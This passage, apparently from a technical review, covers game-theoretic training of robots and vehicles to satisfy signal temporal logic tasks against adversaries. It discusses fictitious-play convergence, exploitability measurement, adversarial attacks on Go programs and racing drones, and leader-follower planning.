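| 3 | right | cover left | 38% | 88% | 0.63 |
| 4 | right | cover right | 30% | 70% | 0.50 |
| 5 | right | cover right | 25% | 58% | 0.50 |
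| 6 | left | cover right | 36% | 50% | 0.43 |
| 50 | right | cover left | 42% | 70% | 0.24 |
| 100 | right | cover left | 43% | 66% | 0.18 |

The average policies circle around the equilibrium, where the ego agent goes left 40% of the time and the opponent covers left 60% of the time. After 100 rounds, the ego agent's average policy guarantees an expected ρ of 0.14, compared with the best possible 0.2. The individual responses never converge. Each one always picks a single gate, which an opponent could cover every time, so the designer has to deploy the average policy rather than the latest response.

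Exploitability doesn't fall in every round, but over many rounds it declines roughly as 1.7 divided by the square root of the number of rounds. At this rate, reaching 0.01 would take about 30,000 rounds, even though each side has only two choices.

### Finding a best response

In the two-gate game, finding a best response means comparing two numbers. For two cars on a 50-step task, the program has to train a neural network. Yang and colleagues use an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent network that can retain information over many steps. Each training pass has four steps:

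1. Sample 15 opponents from the other side's average policy and simulate 50 steps against them.
2. Compute ρ for each trajectory.
3. Calculate how a small change in each network weight would affect the average ρ.
4. Adjust all the weights slightly, to raise ρ if the program is training the ego agent or lower it if it is training the opponent.

After 200 passes, the program adds the network to its side's collection of past responses. The other side's average stays fixed throughout the round, so the program solves an ordinary optimisation problem rather than a game.

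The third step uses backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks. The weights determine the commands, the commands determine the states, and the states determine the predicates and ρ. If every link in this chain has a derivative, the program can multiply the derivatives to get the effect of any weight on ρ.

With derivatives, a program can compute which moves to change, and in which direction, instead of finding out by trial and error. In the earlier example on a line, the ego agent advances by 1 in each of its four moves and the opponent presses on, which gives ρ = −0.5. This value comes from the distance at step 4. Lengthening any of the four moves reduces that distance by the same amount, so ρ has a derivative of −1 with respect to each move. Shortening every move to 0.9 raises ρ to −0.1, and shortening them to 0.8 raises it to 0.2, so the task succeeds. Reaching position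 3 now has the smaller margin, so the derivative changes sign and the next adjustment lengthens the moves again.

The method needs a dynamics model with usable derivatives. Cars and drones in free space usually have one, but robots that push against the ground may not. Meng and colleagues tested a gradient-based method on single-agent STL tasks. It did well on a robot arm and much worse on a quadrotor with a full dynamic model, and it failed completely on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. They suspect the simulator's approximate derivatives did not match the robot's true motion.

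Long tasks are also difficult because backpropagation multiplies derivatives across every step. Over 50 steps, a factor of 0.9 per step shrinks the gradient to 0.5% of its original size, while a factor of 1.1 makes it 117 times larger. Bozkurt and colleagues list these vanishing and exploding gradients among the drawbacks of differentiating through long histories. The car task in STLGame lasts only 50 steps, or five seconds at ten steps per second.

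### Smoothing the formula

The minima and maxima in ρ cause another problem. The derivative of a minimum depends only on its smallest term. If a drone passes too close to its opponent at steps 20 and 35, the program first corrects the worse violation. This may worsen the other one, and training can then alternate between the two.

Yash Vardhan Pant, Houssam Abbas and Rahul Mangharam proposed controlling systems with a smooth version of ρ in 2017. A common smooth maximum of n numbers is

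(1/κ) · ln(e^(κa₁) + e^(κa₂) + ... + e^(κaₙ)),

where the designer chooses the sharpness κ. If a is the largest of the numbers, the sum in brackets is at least e^(κa) and at most n·e^(κa). Taking logarithms and dividing by κ shows that the smooth maximum is never below a, and exceeds it by at most (ln n)/κ. For 50 time steps and κ = 10, the error is at most 3.91/10 = 0.39. The smooth minimum reverses all the signs, so it can be too low by the same amount but never too high.

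Smoothing therefore makes "always" look harder to satisfy than it is, and "eventually" easier. Suppose a drone hovers 0.2 metres outside its landing area for all 50 steps. Its true ρ for "eventually reach the area" is −0.2, but the smooth value is −0.2 + 0.39 = 0.19, which wrongly indicates success. The error is as large as possible here because all 50 values are equal, and it would almost disappear if one step were much better than the rest. In a nested formula, the errors of the operators can add up.

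A larger κ reduces the error but again concentrates the derivative on one term. For a maximum of two terms, 1.0 and 0.9, a κ of 10 gives them 73% and 27% of the derivative, while a κ of 100 gives the larger term more than 99.99%. A designer can train with a moderate κ but should judge the finished policy by the exact ρ.

### Averaging without mixing commands

A network that outputs the average of past responses' commands doesn't behave like a mixture of those responses. If one past response steers left to take the left gate and another steers right to take the right gate, the average command is straight ahead, into the wall between them. Picking one of the responses at random at every step has much the same effect, because the left and right commands partly cancel out.

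At the start of the encounter, the ego agent has to draw one of the past responses with equal probability and follow it to the end. The designer must store every network, but 100 small networks take little memory.

Fictitious self-play, which Johannes Heinrich, Marc Lanctot and David Silver introduced in 2015, can instead train one network to imitate the average policy. Yang and colleagues found that this worked poorly for STL games, and that sampling from the stored responses gave more stable and less exploitable results. One likely reason is that an imitating network can blend commands that belong to different plans.

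The opponent doesn't see which response the ego agent has drawn, but it may be able to infer it from the first few moves. For example, an ego agent that drifts left early has probably drawn a plan for the left gate. Training can account for this because the opponent's recurrent network observes those moves and can learn to react to them.

### Learning from the final reward alone

A program can also search for a best response by reinforcement learning, which needs no derivatives of the dynamics or the formula. Yang and colleagues tested PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, with the same recurrent network design as the gradient method and the same budget of 200 × 15 × 50 = 150,000 simulation steps per round. Fictitious play did not converge with PPO as the best-response step. PPO's training loss fell, but the policies' results did not improve.

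The gradient method gets much more information than PPO from the same simulations. In 150,000 steps, PPO runs 3,000 complete trajectories and receives one informative number, ρ, for each. The gradient method also computes the derivative of ρ with respect to each command, which gives 100 derivatives per trajectory for a car with two commands per step. This requires access to the model. The comparison shows that PPO is less efficient with this reward, but not whether it would succeed with a larger budget.

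Later work without opponents suggests that the reward is a large part of the problem. In TGPO, Meng and colleagues use PPO too, but they give the agent a concrete schedule of subgoals and reward its progress at every step. They tested different versions of the reward on ten STL tasks for a point moving in a plane:

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| final ρ only | 11.7% |
| plus a penalty for breaking a safety rule | 46.9% |
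| plus a reward for being close to the current subgoal | 84.6% |
| full method | 89.0% |

The full method also succeeded in 61.6% of runs on the four-legged Ant, where the gradient-based method had failed.

An agent that receives frequent rewards can still fail if it lacks the right memory. Bozkurt and colleagues tested their reward machines, which are automata with clocks, on five simulated systems ranging from a cart with a pole to a robotic hand. The controlled part had to reach a region on one side and then a region on the other, returning to the centre within 30 steps of each visit and never going too far out. The agents with reward machines learned to satisfy the formula in all or nearly all runs. Other PPO agents received an updated ρ at every step and had either an LSTM or a record of up to 500 past observations. Their performance dropped sharply when the researchers added the 30-step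 deadline.

Either method could in principle replace the gradient step in fictitious play, because the opponent's average policy is fixed during each round and can be treated as part of the environment. But TGPO chooses its schedule before the run starts, so if the opponent delays the ego agent past a scheduled time, the agent misses the subgoal even if the formula allows a later arrival. A reward machine's memory tracks progress on the task but not the opponent's past behaviour, so the policy would need additional memory to recognise which opponent it is facing.

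Bozkurt and colleagues name stochastic games, in which several agents and chance determine the next state, as a possible extension. There is a precedent for linear temporal logic, which has no deadlines. *Learning Optimal Strategies for Temporal Tasks in Stochastic Games* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2021) derives controllers by reinforcement learning against an adversarial environment that is completely unknown at the start.

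### What the convergence proofs cover

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that fictitious play brings exploitability to zero in every finite zero-sum game. John Danskin extended the result in 1954 to games with infinitely many choices, provided the sets of choices are compact and the payoff is continuous. Continuous commands alone therefore do not prevent convergence. However, both proofs assume that each side finds an exact best response in every round.

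In 2006, David Leslie and Edmund Collins relaxed this assumption with generalised weakened fictitious play. Their update is

π(k+1) = (1 − α) π(k) + α (approximate best response + disturbance),

where the approximate response may fall short of the best result by ε. The step size α must shrink to zero, but slowly enough that the steps add up to infinity, as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on do. The error ε must also shrink to zero, and the disturbances must average out over time. Under these conditions, the averages still converge to equilibrium in finite zero-sum games.

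STLGame meets the condition on the step size, but nothing ensures that the error shrinks. Every round has the same training budget, and gradient methods can stop at a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves but a very different policy would beat. The theory therefore explains why the method might converge but does not prove convergence.

A persistent error can make an unsolved game look solved. Suppose the opponent in the two-gate game never learns in training that it can cover the right gate. It always covers the left gate, so the ego agent's best response in every round is to go right, which gives ρ = +1. Neither training procedure can find an improvement, so the measured exploitability is zero. But an opponent that covered the right gate would bring ρ down to −1, so the true exploitability is 2.

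Measuring exploitability by training generally has this problem, because a learned best response gives only a lower bound on how much a policy can lose. The mixed-integer solver in counterexample-guided synthesis does give an upper bound, but only for much simpler models.

### How many rounds it takes

Robinson's proof also implies that, in a game with m choices on one side and n on the other, exploitability after t rounds is at most a constant times t^(−1/(m+n−2)). For the two-gate game this gives t^(−1/2), in line with the rounds worked out above. The bound weakens quickly as the number of choices grows. If each side has only two commands per step and fixes a 50-step plan in advance, it has 2^50 plans. The exponent is then about −1/(2 × 10^15), which guarantees almost no progress in any realistic number of rounds.

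Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate at which exploitability falls under fictitious play is t^(−1/2) in all finite zero-sum games. Researchers have since proved this for some types of game, including generalised versions of rock, paper, scissors, under certain starting conditions and rules for breaking ties. In ordinary rock, paper, scissors, fictitious play chooses rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times and so on, and exploitability falls like 1.33/√t.

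Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, found much slower convergence in a game where two players each pick one of n options and one of them scores a point if the picks match. The rate can be as slow as t^(−1/n), but only if someone deliberately breaks ties between equally good responses in the worst way. The result left open whether such slow convergence could occur without exact ties, which are unlikely between trained networks in practice.

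*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) shows that fictitious play can converge slowly even without ties after the first step. It constructs a game with ten choices per side in which exploitability falls only like t^(−1/3), where t is the number of steps. The game contains three linked copies of rock, paper, scissors. Fictitious play stays in one copy for a long phase, then moves to the next, and the links between the copies cancel much of the progress. Phase k lasts about k² steps and adds about k to the total a player could have gained by switching to the best single choice. After k phases, t is proportional to k³ and this total to k². Exploitability is the total divided by t, so it is proportional to 1/k, or t^(−1/3).

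*Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) proves that the exponent can be arbitrarily close to zero. For every whole number k ≥ 2, the researchers construct a game with (k+1)² − 5 choices per side in which fictitious play converges at a rate of t^(−1/k). For example, 76 choices per side are enough for a rate of t^(−1/8). Each game contains the previous one, plus extra choices that repeatedly undo part of its progress. After a prescribed first move, each player always has a single best response, so the slow rate does not depend on ties. The researchers developed the construction with the help of ChatGPT and Gemini, and the proof assistant Lean has checked the proof.

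The following table shows what these rates mean in practice if the constant in front is 1. The actual constant depends on the game.

| Rate | Exploitability after 50 rounds | After 100 rounds | Rounds needed to reach 0.1 | Rounds needed to reach 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t | 0.02 | 0.01 | 10 | 100 |
| t^(−1/2) | 0.14 | 0.10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| t^(−1/3) | 0.27 | 0.22 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| t^(−1/4) | 0.38 | 0.32 | 10,000 | 100 million |
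| t^(−1/8) | 0.61 | 0.56 | 100 million | 10^16 |

Yang and colleagues ran 50 rounds for cars and 100 for drones. Each round took about ten minutes on a laptop processor, so the runs lasted roughly 8 and 17 hours. At that speed, 10,000 rounds would take ten weeks and a million would take 19 years.

Their measured exploitability nevertheless fell close to zero, faster than the t^(−1/2) rate would suggest. One plausible explanation is that the tasks need little randomisation. If the best response on each side is the same policy in every round after some point, earlier mistakes make up a shrinking share of the average, and exploitability falls like 1/t. Another plausible explanation is that the trained opponents missed stronger attacks, so the measured value was too low. The exploitability curve alone is not enough to distinguish between the two.

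### Faster variants

Several variants of fictitious play converge faster. Follow the perturbed leader adds random noise before choosing each response, and Daskalakis and Pan note that it converges at a rate of t^(−1/2). In anticipatory fictitious play, each player responds to the opponent's past choices and also to the choice the opponent would make next. Each player must therefore compute more than one response per round, which is quick for a payoff table but could double the training time when each response is a neural network.

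*Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (Markakis and Santorinaios, 2026) changes the weight given to the new response. Ordinary fictitious play always uses 1/(k+1), whereas this method chooses the weight that minimises exploitability each round. When two responses are tied, the best weight can be zero, which would stop progress, so the method requires a small minimum weight. The paper proves a convergence rate of 1/t, with a constant that depends on the game.

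In the two-gate game, starting again from two fair coins, the best weight in the first round is 0.2. It lowers exploitability to 0.40, while the ordinary weight of 1/2 raises it to 1.00. If ties are broken favorably, the next two rounds lower exploitability further, to 0.27 and then 0.22. Ordinary fictitious play needs 57 rounds to get that low.

With a payoff table, a computer can find the best weight almost instantly. In STLGame, measuring the exploitability of each candidate weight would require training new best responses for both sides. With five candidates per round, the search could take several times as long as the round, and errors in the trained responses could make it choose the wrong weight.

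## Do the learned policies hold up against opponents they have not met?

Yang and colleagues tested STLGame in two simulated contests, one between cars and one between drones. Their equilibrium policy, the average that fictitious play produces, performed almost as well against a different set of opponents, while a policy trained for one set failed almost completely against another. But in the car contest, even the equilibrium policy failed in more than four out of five runs, and it might fail more often against a stronger attacker.

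### The two contests

The two cars have identical dynamics, and an encounter lasts 50 steps of 0.1 seconds. The ego car must enter an intermediate goal and a final goal, stay out of a forbidden disc and keep a safe distance from its opponent. The formula accepts the goals in either order, despite their names. The drones also have 50 steps. The ego drone must reach a goal area, avoid a forbidden column, keep its distance from the opponent and stay at heights from 1 to 5 in one zone and from 0 to 3 in another. The separation rule compares squared distances, so ρ is not simply a margin in metres here.

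Yang and colleagues ran each contest from five initial conditions. The average measured exploitability fell almost to zero with gradient-based best responses, but not with PPO.

To test the policies against new opponents, the researchers collected a pool of "elite" opponent policies and split it into a seen set and an unseen set. They trained a specialist policy as a best response to the average of the seen set only, then ran the specialist and the equilibrium policy against both sets.

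| Contest | Ego policy | Average ρ, seen | Tasks completed, seen | Average ρ, unseen | Tasks completed, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | equilibrium | −0.06 ± 0.12 | 18.7% | −0.12 ± 0.17 | 16.7% |
| Cars | best response to seen | −0.02 ± 0.02 | 20.0% | −0.21 ± 0.24 | 2.0% |
| Drones | equilibrium | 0.10 ± 0.06 | 94.7% | 0.01 ± 0.27 | 88.0% |
| Drones | best response to seen | 0.09 ± 0.05 | 96.0% | −0.73 ± 0.16 | 0.0% |

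Against the opponents it trained on, the specialist completes slightly more tasks than the equilibrium policy. Its success rate drops sharply against the others, from 96% to 0% in the drone contest. All eight percentages are consistent with 150 runs per entry. If so, the equilibrium car policy succeeded 28 times against seen opponents and 25 times against unseen ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. The specialist car policy's successes fell from 30 to 3, which chance could not plausibly explain.

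The equilibrium drone policy succeeds in 88% of runs against unseen opponents, but its average ρ is only 0.01. If its successes have the same margin as against seen opponents, about 0.10, the other 12% of runs must average about −0.65. That would give a spread of about 0.25, close to the 0.27 in the table. So when this policy fails, it probably fails about as badly as the specialist does.

The "unseen" opponents may have been new only to the specialist. The split kept one set of opponents out of the specialist's training, but both sets came from the same pool. If Yang and colleagues took that pool from their fictitious-play runs, the equilibrium policy had already trained against all of it. The test would then fairly show the specialist's weakness against new opponents but overstate how well the equilibrium policy handles them.

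### An unwinnable game or a weak policy?

Yang and colleagues attribute the low success rates to the starting positions, because an opponent that starts on the ego agent's destination can make the task impossible. They tried to avoid starts that clearly favoured one side, and they argue that the comparison between policies matters more than the absolute rates.

The starting positions give this explanation some support. If the positions are paired in the order the paper lists them, the two cars start between 0.15 and 1.12 units apart, and the drones between 0.56 and 1.81. A drone can also climb or dive past an opponent, while a car has to drive around it. A success rate of 20% over five starts is consistent with the ego car always winning from one start and always losing from the other four. Separate success rates for each start would show whether that happened.

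The exploitability curve would look the same whether the true exploitability is close to zero or the gradient method overlooked good ego policies. In the first case, no ego policy could do much better against the equilibrium opponent, and the car game is a losing one for the ego on average.

Two checks would separate the explanations. The first tests whether the task is impossible to guarantee from a given start. It fixes a path for the opponent, gives the ego agent the whole path in advance, and replaces the ego agent's car with a point that can move in any direction at the car's top speed, without needing time to turn. This problem has only two position variables, a clock, and a record of the goals visited, so it is small enough to solve on a grid. If even this ego agent can't complete the task, no car policy can guarantee it from that start.

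Most starts will pass that check, because a fixed path can't react the way a moving opponent can. The second check treats both cars as such points and solves the full game on a grid. With 50 grid values for each of the four position variables, and four possible records of which goals the ego agent has visited, there are 25 million cases per time step, which is feasible to compute. The designer then runs fictitious play on the same simplified game. If the learned policy loses from starts where the grid solution wins, the training is at fault. If the two agree, the low success rate probably comes from the game itself.

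### Why trained attackers give only a lower bound

As the two-gate game showed, a trained attacker can miss the strongest attack, so the exploitability measured with it is only a lower bound. Yang and colleagues use the best policy that appears during gradient training as the best response, so their measurement misses any attack that the training missed.

*Sharpening the Spear* (Fan, Lei and Chang, 2025) presents a method for attacking driving policies trained by reinforcement learning. The method first trains a model to imitate successful attacks, then uses that model to guide an attacker that continues to learn. It causes more collisions than earlier attack methods, so testing a policy only against those earlier attacks would have made it look safer than it was.

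A falling exploitability curve is also ambiguous. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) studies Solly, a program that learned Liar's Poker by self-play, and trains separate attackers against frozen copies of it. The attackers earned an average reward of about 1.0 per round against a copy with only 10,000 training steps, and less against copies trained for longer. Solly probably became harder to beat, but an attacker of fixed strength would also find fewer weaknesses in a more complicated policy, even if large ones remained. The paper therefore treats its figure as a lower bound on exploitability.

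Measured exploitability also depends on the attack algorithm. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a PPO attacker against a frozen policy until the attacker stops improving, and uses the attacker's success rate as the policy's exploitability. That is reasonable in a game where PPO learns well, but PPO could barely learn in STLGame, so a PPO attacker would have made almost any policy look safe. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) guards against this by training one attacker with PPO, one with an older policy-gradient method, and one that looks a single step ahead. Each gets 50,000 simulated runs, and only the strongest attacker's result is used. That result is still a lower bound on exploitability, but it no longer depends on one algorithm.

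### What happened to the Go programs

Go provides the clearest evidence that self-play can leave large weaknesses in a policy. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself and plays far better than almost any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022) trained an attacker that beat it in more than 97% of games. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network for its response to any position but had no access to the network's weights.

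This attacker plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo because KataGo wrongly evaluates groups of stones that form a ring and lets the attacker capture them. The same attack worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it themselves.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already created the first by adding hand-made examples of the ring attack to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. For the third, they built a program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. They trained a new opponent to attack each defended program. In this table, search is the number of positions the defender's program visits before each move. The KataGo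 version in the first row already played at a superhuman level with 64.

| Defence | Result against earlier attacks | New attacker's win rate | Defender's search | New attacker's training compute, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of the ring attack | defended well against the original attacker | 91% | 512 | 6% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | lost a few percent of games | 81% | 512 | under 5% |
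| Vision transformer | lost 2.5% of games at a search of 512 | 78% | 65,536 | not comparable |

The attacker in the first row had found a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't legally recapture. The developer added examples of this trick too. Another ring attack still won 56% of games against the updated program from May 2024, at a search of 65,536 visits.

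The defences made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games in the second row won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096 positions per move. But the final attacker from the nine rounds, which had used 26% of the defender's compute, still won 42% of games when the defender searched 65,536 positions per move.

The weakness persisted after a change of network, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program that only plays its equal may never reach the unusual positions in which it is weak. They suggest that methods that maintain a population of strategies might help. Fictitious play is one such method. It keeps a policy from forgetting old opponents, but it doesn't ensure that the stored responses include every important attack. The defender from the nine rounds illustrates this risk, since it beat all the attackers it had trained against but lost to a new one.

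The weakness apparently persists. In August 2026 Ke Jie, who has won eight world titles, said in a livestream that a human can beat top Go programs by playing deliberately confused moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). This is a player's claim and not a controlled test. Humans do much less well with ordinary good play. A month earlier Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026), but he had a two-stone head start and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). A match against the best human is therefore weak evidence of what a specialised attacker could do.

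### Racing drones and self-driving cars

A learned policy can do worse against a weak opponent than against a strong one. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained two simulated drones to race each other and then flew the policy on real 32-gram quadrotors. In simulation, it won 91% of its races against policies from other training methods. In the real world, one of those other policies flew so poorly that it lost to all the others. Against this opponent, the self-play policy crashed in all three races, twice while clearly ahead, and all three were draws. Pasumarti and colleagues think the bad flying created situations that had not come up in training. Three races are too few to estimate a crash rate.

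In a much larger test, *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of choosing training partners across 64,000 simulated four-drone races. Four drones that learned together avoided one another almost perfectly, because each had settled on its own line through the course. But when one of these policies raced copies of itself, it completed only about 60% of the course on average.

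Policies from fictitious self-play did better, with about 80% completion against mixed opponents. League play did better still. It adds a fixed pool of policies from other training methods to the past versions that fictitious self-play uses. This suggests an easy improvement to STLGame, whose opponents all come from one method. The league policy also raced real drones and a Swiss champion, and completed over 90% of the course on average. However, all its opponents were trying to win a race, whereas an opponent in STLGame gains by making the ego agent fail, even if it ruins its own chances of success.

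In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) moved their driving policies from the simulator used for training to another one, CARLA, with different traffic. In some runs the policy pulled out to pass a vehicle while another car was approaching. Both cars braked, and then neither made room. In training, the oncoming car would have run the same policy and might have given way. The policy also sometimes ran red lights by driving around the stop line through the oncoming lane, because the training penalty applied only to crossing the line in its own lane. That failure did not involve an opponent, but an attacker could learn to provoke it.

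*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It tests self-play policies with partners from independent training runs and with vehicles that replay recorded human trips without reacting to anything. The method kept its advantage in both tests. The recorded trips are a useful check on ordinary traffic, but none of the drivers was trying to cause a collision.

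### What an independent evaluation should report

The attackers should come from outside the training run. One team freezes the ego policy, and another trains new attackers against it, using several algorithms and random starting points. The designer may use some of these attackers to improve the policy but should keep others for the final test, because the Go defences looked good against every attack they had trained on. The test should also include clumsy and erratic opponents, like the drone that Pasumarti and colleagues encountered by accident.

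A result against an attacker is hard to interpret without the attacker's compute budget. Tseng and colleagues state this budget as a share of the compute that trained the defender, which makes different systems easier to compare. For the cars in STLGame, a 5% budget would be two and a half of the 50 training rounds, or about 25 minutes on a laptop, and a 26% budget would be a little over two hours. The report should plot the damage against the budget, because if the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the true exploitability is probably higher. It should also state whether the attacker could query the policy, read its weights or only watch it act.

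Averages can hide serious failures. In the drone contest, the median run against unseen opponents succeeded, but 12% of the runs failed, probably badly. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own scores, since taking medians and cutting off extreme values can obscure remaining failures. An evaluation should therefore report the worst run, the violation rate and the average for each starting position and attacker. It should also include enough runs to catch rare failures. If a policy fails once in 200 runs on average, a test with 150 runs has a 47% chance of recording no failures.

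Finally, the evaluators should try their attackers on a game small enough to solve exactly. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) does this for finite games with hidden information, using linear programming to find the true best response. Its exploitability figure is an average over the players, so in a two-player game it is half the sum that Yang and colleagues use. The paper also warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle policies. Evaluators could do the same for STL with a finite-state game like the one in *Enforcing Signal Temporal Logic Specifications in Multi-Agent Adversarial Environments*.

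For example, two agents could move on a grid of 25 cells for five steps, each staying put or moving to a neighbouring cell at every step. The ego agent has to reach a goal without meeting its opponent. There are 625 pairs of positions, and at most 6,250 situations once the step number and whether the ego agent has reached the goal are included. A computer can find the best worst-case probability of success by working backwards through these situations and solving a five-by-five table of moves in each. The opponent has only 3,125 possible sequences of moves, so the computer can also calculate the learned policy's exact exploitability by trying every sequence against each stored network. If the trained attackers find an exploitability of 0.1 when the true figure is 0.6, a near-zero estimate from them on a larger task is no evidence of safety.

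## What changes if the other agents are not purely adversarial?

Most drones and drivers have their own goals and no interest in making the ego agent fail. A policy designed for malicious agents can therefore give up on tasks that would have succeeded. Suppose a delivery drone has 60 seconds to reach its landing pad, and the only route is a narrow corridor that takes 15 seconds to fly through. Another drone is hovering in the corridor and could stay for the full minute, so a worst-case planner reports that the task is infeasible. If the other drone has its own delivery to make and will leave by second 40, the delivery drone can wait and still reach the pad in time. A worst-case planner has no basis for choosing to wait, because every policy fails if the other drone never leaves.

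Cui and colleagues raise this objection to robust STL planning in general. The usual reply is that any weaker guarantee leaves out some opponent, and a designer who knows nothing about the opponent's policy can't rule that one out. Yang and colleagues therefore describe the equilibrium policy as the best case for robustness against opponents it has not met. Their specialist policies, trained for one set of opponents, almost always failed against the other. A wrong guess about the opponent can also make the ego agent fail a task it could have completed safely. If the corridor had a 50-second detour, an ego agent that waited until second 40 for the other drone to leave would no longer have time to take it.

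The two arguments are based on different assumptions about what the designer knows about the other agent, so both can be right. The designer's possible gains depend on that knowledge.

### When the other agent's goal is known

Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Stackelberg game approach for signal temporal logic motion planning*, model the encounter as a leader-follower (Stackelberg) game. The ego agent, as leader, fixes and publishes an open-loop plan. The follower reads the plan and then chooses commands that satisfy its own STL formula φF, which the leader knows. The leader's plan must satisfy the leader's formula φL for every follower response that satisfies φF. If no such response exists, the follower is assumed to apply zero input.

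In the corridor example, suppose φF requires the other drone to be at its own pad from second 40 to second 60. The ego agent can announce that it will enter at second 41 and land at second 56, because any response that satisfies φF keeps the other drone out of the corridor during that time. If φF only required the other drone to reach its pad at some point before second 40, the same plan would be unsafe. The other drone could reach its pad at second 30, return to the corridor at second 45 and still satisfy φF.

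A cooperative solution leaves the follower at least one successful response, while an antagonistic solution leaves it none, so that it gives up and stops interfering. An antagonistic solution would not help in the corridor, because a drone that gives up while hovering there stays in the way.

The set of successful responses changes with the leader's plan, so a planner can't list it in advance. Cui and colleagues instead use the mixed-integer encoding, which gives each formula a binary variable that equals 1 when the formula holds. They then require

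zL ≥ zF for every follower sequence.

The constraint requires zL = 1 whenever the follower succeeds (zF = 1), and has no effect if the follower fails. A cooperative solution also requires at least one follower sequence with zF = 1. The program minimises k, an upper bound on the leader's cost under every successful response.

This turns two nested optimisation problems into one, but the follower may have infinitely many sequences. A CEGIS loop handles them by starting from a few random follower sequences, computing a plan, and searching for a response that meets φF while breaking φL or pushing the cost above k. Any plan the loop returns satisfies all the constraints. A cooperative plan may not have the lowest possible cost, because the result can depend on the random start. An antagonistic plan is optimal if the solver finds the optimum in each pass, since its cost is always calculated for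 a follower with zero input.

In the first case study, the leader and follower jointly control the acceleration of a single vehicle, but they have different goals for which regions it should visit and when. The cost is almost exactly the leader's −ρ, apart from a tiny penalty on effort.

| Treatment of the follower | Cost | Leader's approximate ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | −0.3613 | 0.36 |
| Antagonistic | −0.9999 | 1.00 |
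| Worst case | 0.0011 | 0 |

Cui and colleagues conclude that modelling the follower's goal greatly reduces conservatism, but the table probably exaggerates the benefit. The follower can accelerate the vehicle by at most 0.01 along each axis, compared with 3 for the leader. Over 12.5 seconds, it can push the vehicle at most ½ × 0.01 × 12.5² = 0.78 off course. The antagonistic plan has a margin of 1.00 without a push, so it should keep about 0.22 against the worst push, if the limits on speed and position leave a little slack. An optimal worst-case plan would do at least as well, which suggests that the worst-case planner returned a poor plan.

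In the second case study, the designer controls one robot, the leader, but not its two followers. The followers must stay within one unit of the leader and also visit their own regions. The leader passes close to those regions so that the followers can succeed, which leaves its own ρ at practically zero. The solver found this plan in 0.95 seconds. A worst-case planner would have no reason to help the followers. But the leader's formula depends only on its own position, so the followers couldn't have made it fail. Neither study, then, tests the method against a follower that can do serious harm. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of agents, and the experiments cover only linear dynamics.

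Publishing a plan is risky if the listener turns out to be hostile, as it would be in the two-gate game. The leader's plan is also open-loop, so it can't correct for a follower that behaves unexpectedly. A follower that never receives the announcement may accidentally fail its own task, in which case zL ≥ zF does not protect the leader.

The same gap appears if the leader has the wrong formula for the follower's goal. Cui and colleagues expect agents to disclose their tasks through common protocols or mission announcements. That is plausible for delivery companies that use the same airspace system, but less plausible for a pedestrian.

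The zero-input assumption is also stronger than it looks. A robot controlled by velocity stands still at zero input, but a vehicle controlled by acceleration keeps coasting. A real drone that can't finish its delivery might hover, land or fly home. If the designer knows the set of possible fallback commands, the leader can plan for all of them, and if the designer knows the fallback policy, the planner can simulate it. If the designer knows neither, Cui and colleagues say, the problem becomes a zero-sum game again. An antagonistic plan relies on this fallback just after it has stopped the other agent from completing its task, when a human operator may be unwilling to keep out of the way.

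### When the designer has recordings of past behaviour

Conformal prediction uses past prediction errors to build regions that contain the next outcome with a chosen probability. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) apply it to STL tasks in *Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis among Uncontrollable Dynamic Agents with Conformal Prediction*. They need no model of the other agents' dynamics or goals, but they do need independent recordings of their behavior, and they assume that new encounters come from the same distribution, whatever the ego agent does.

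Some of the recordings train a program that predicts the other agents' paths. The largest training error for agent i at time τ becomes a scale σ(τ, i). Each of the remaining recordings, the calibration runs, then gets a single score:

R = the largest value of (prediction error at τ for agent i) / σ(τ, i), over all times and agents.

Without the scale, errors at distant times would dominate the score, and the regions for the next few seconds would be needlessly large.

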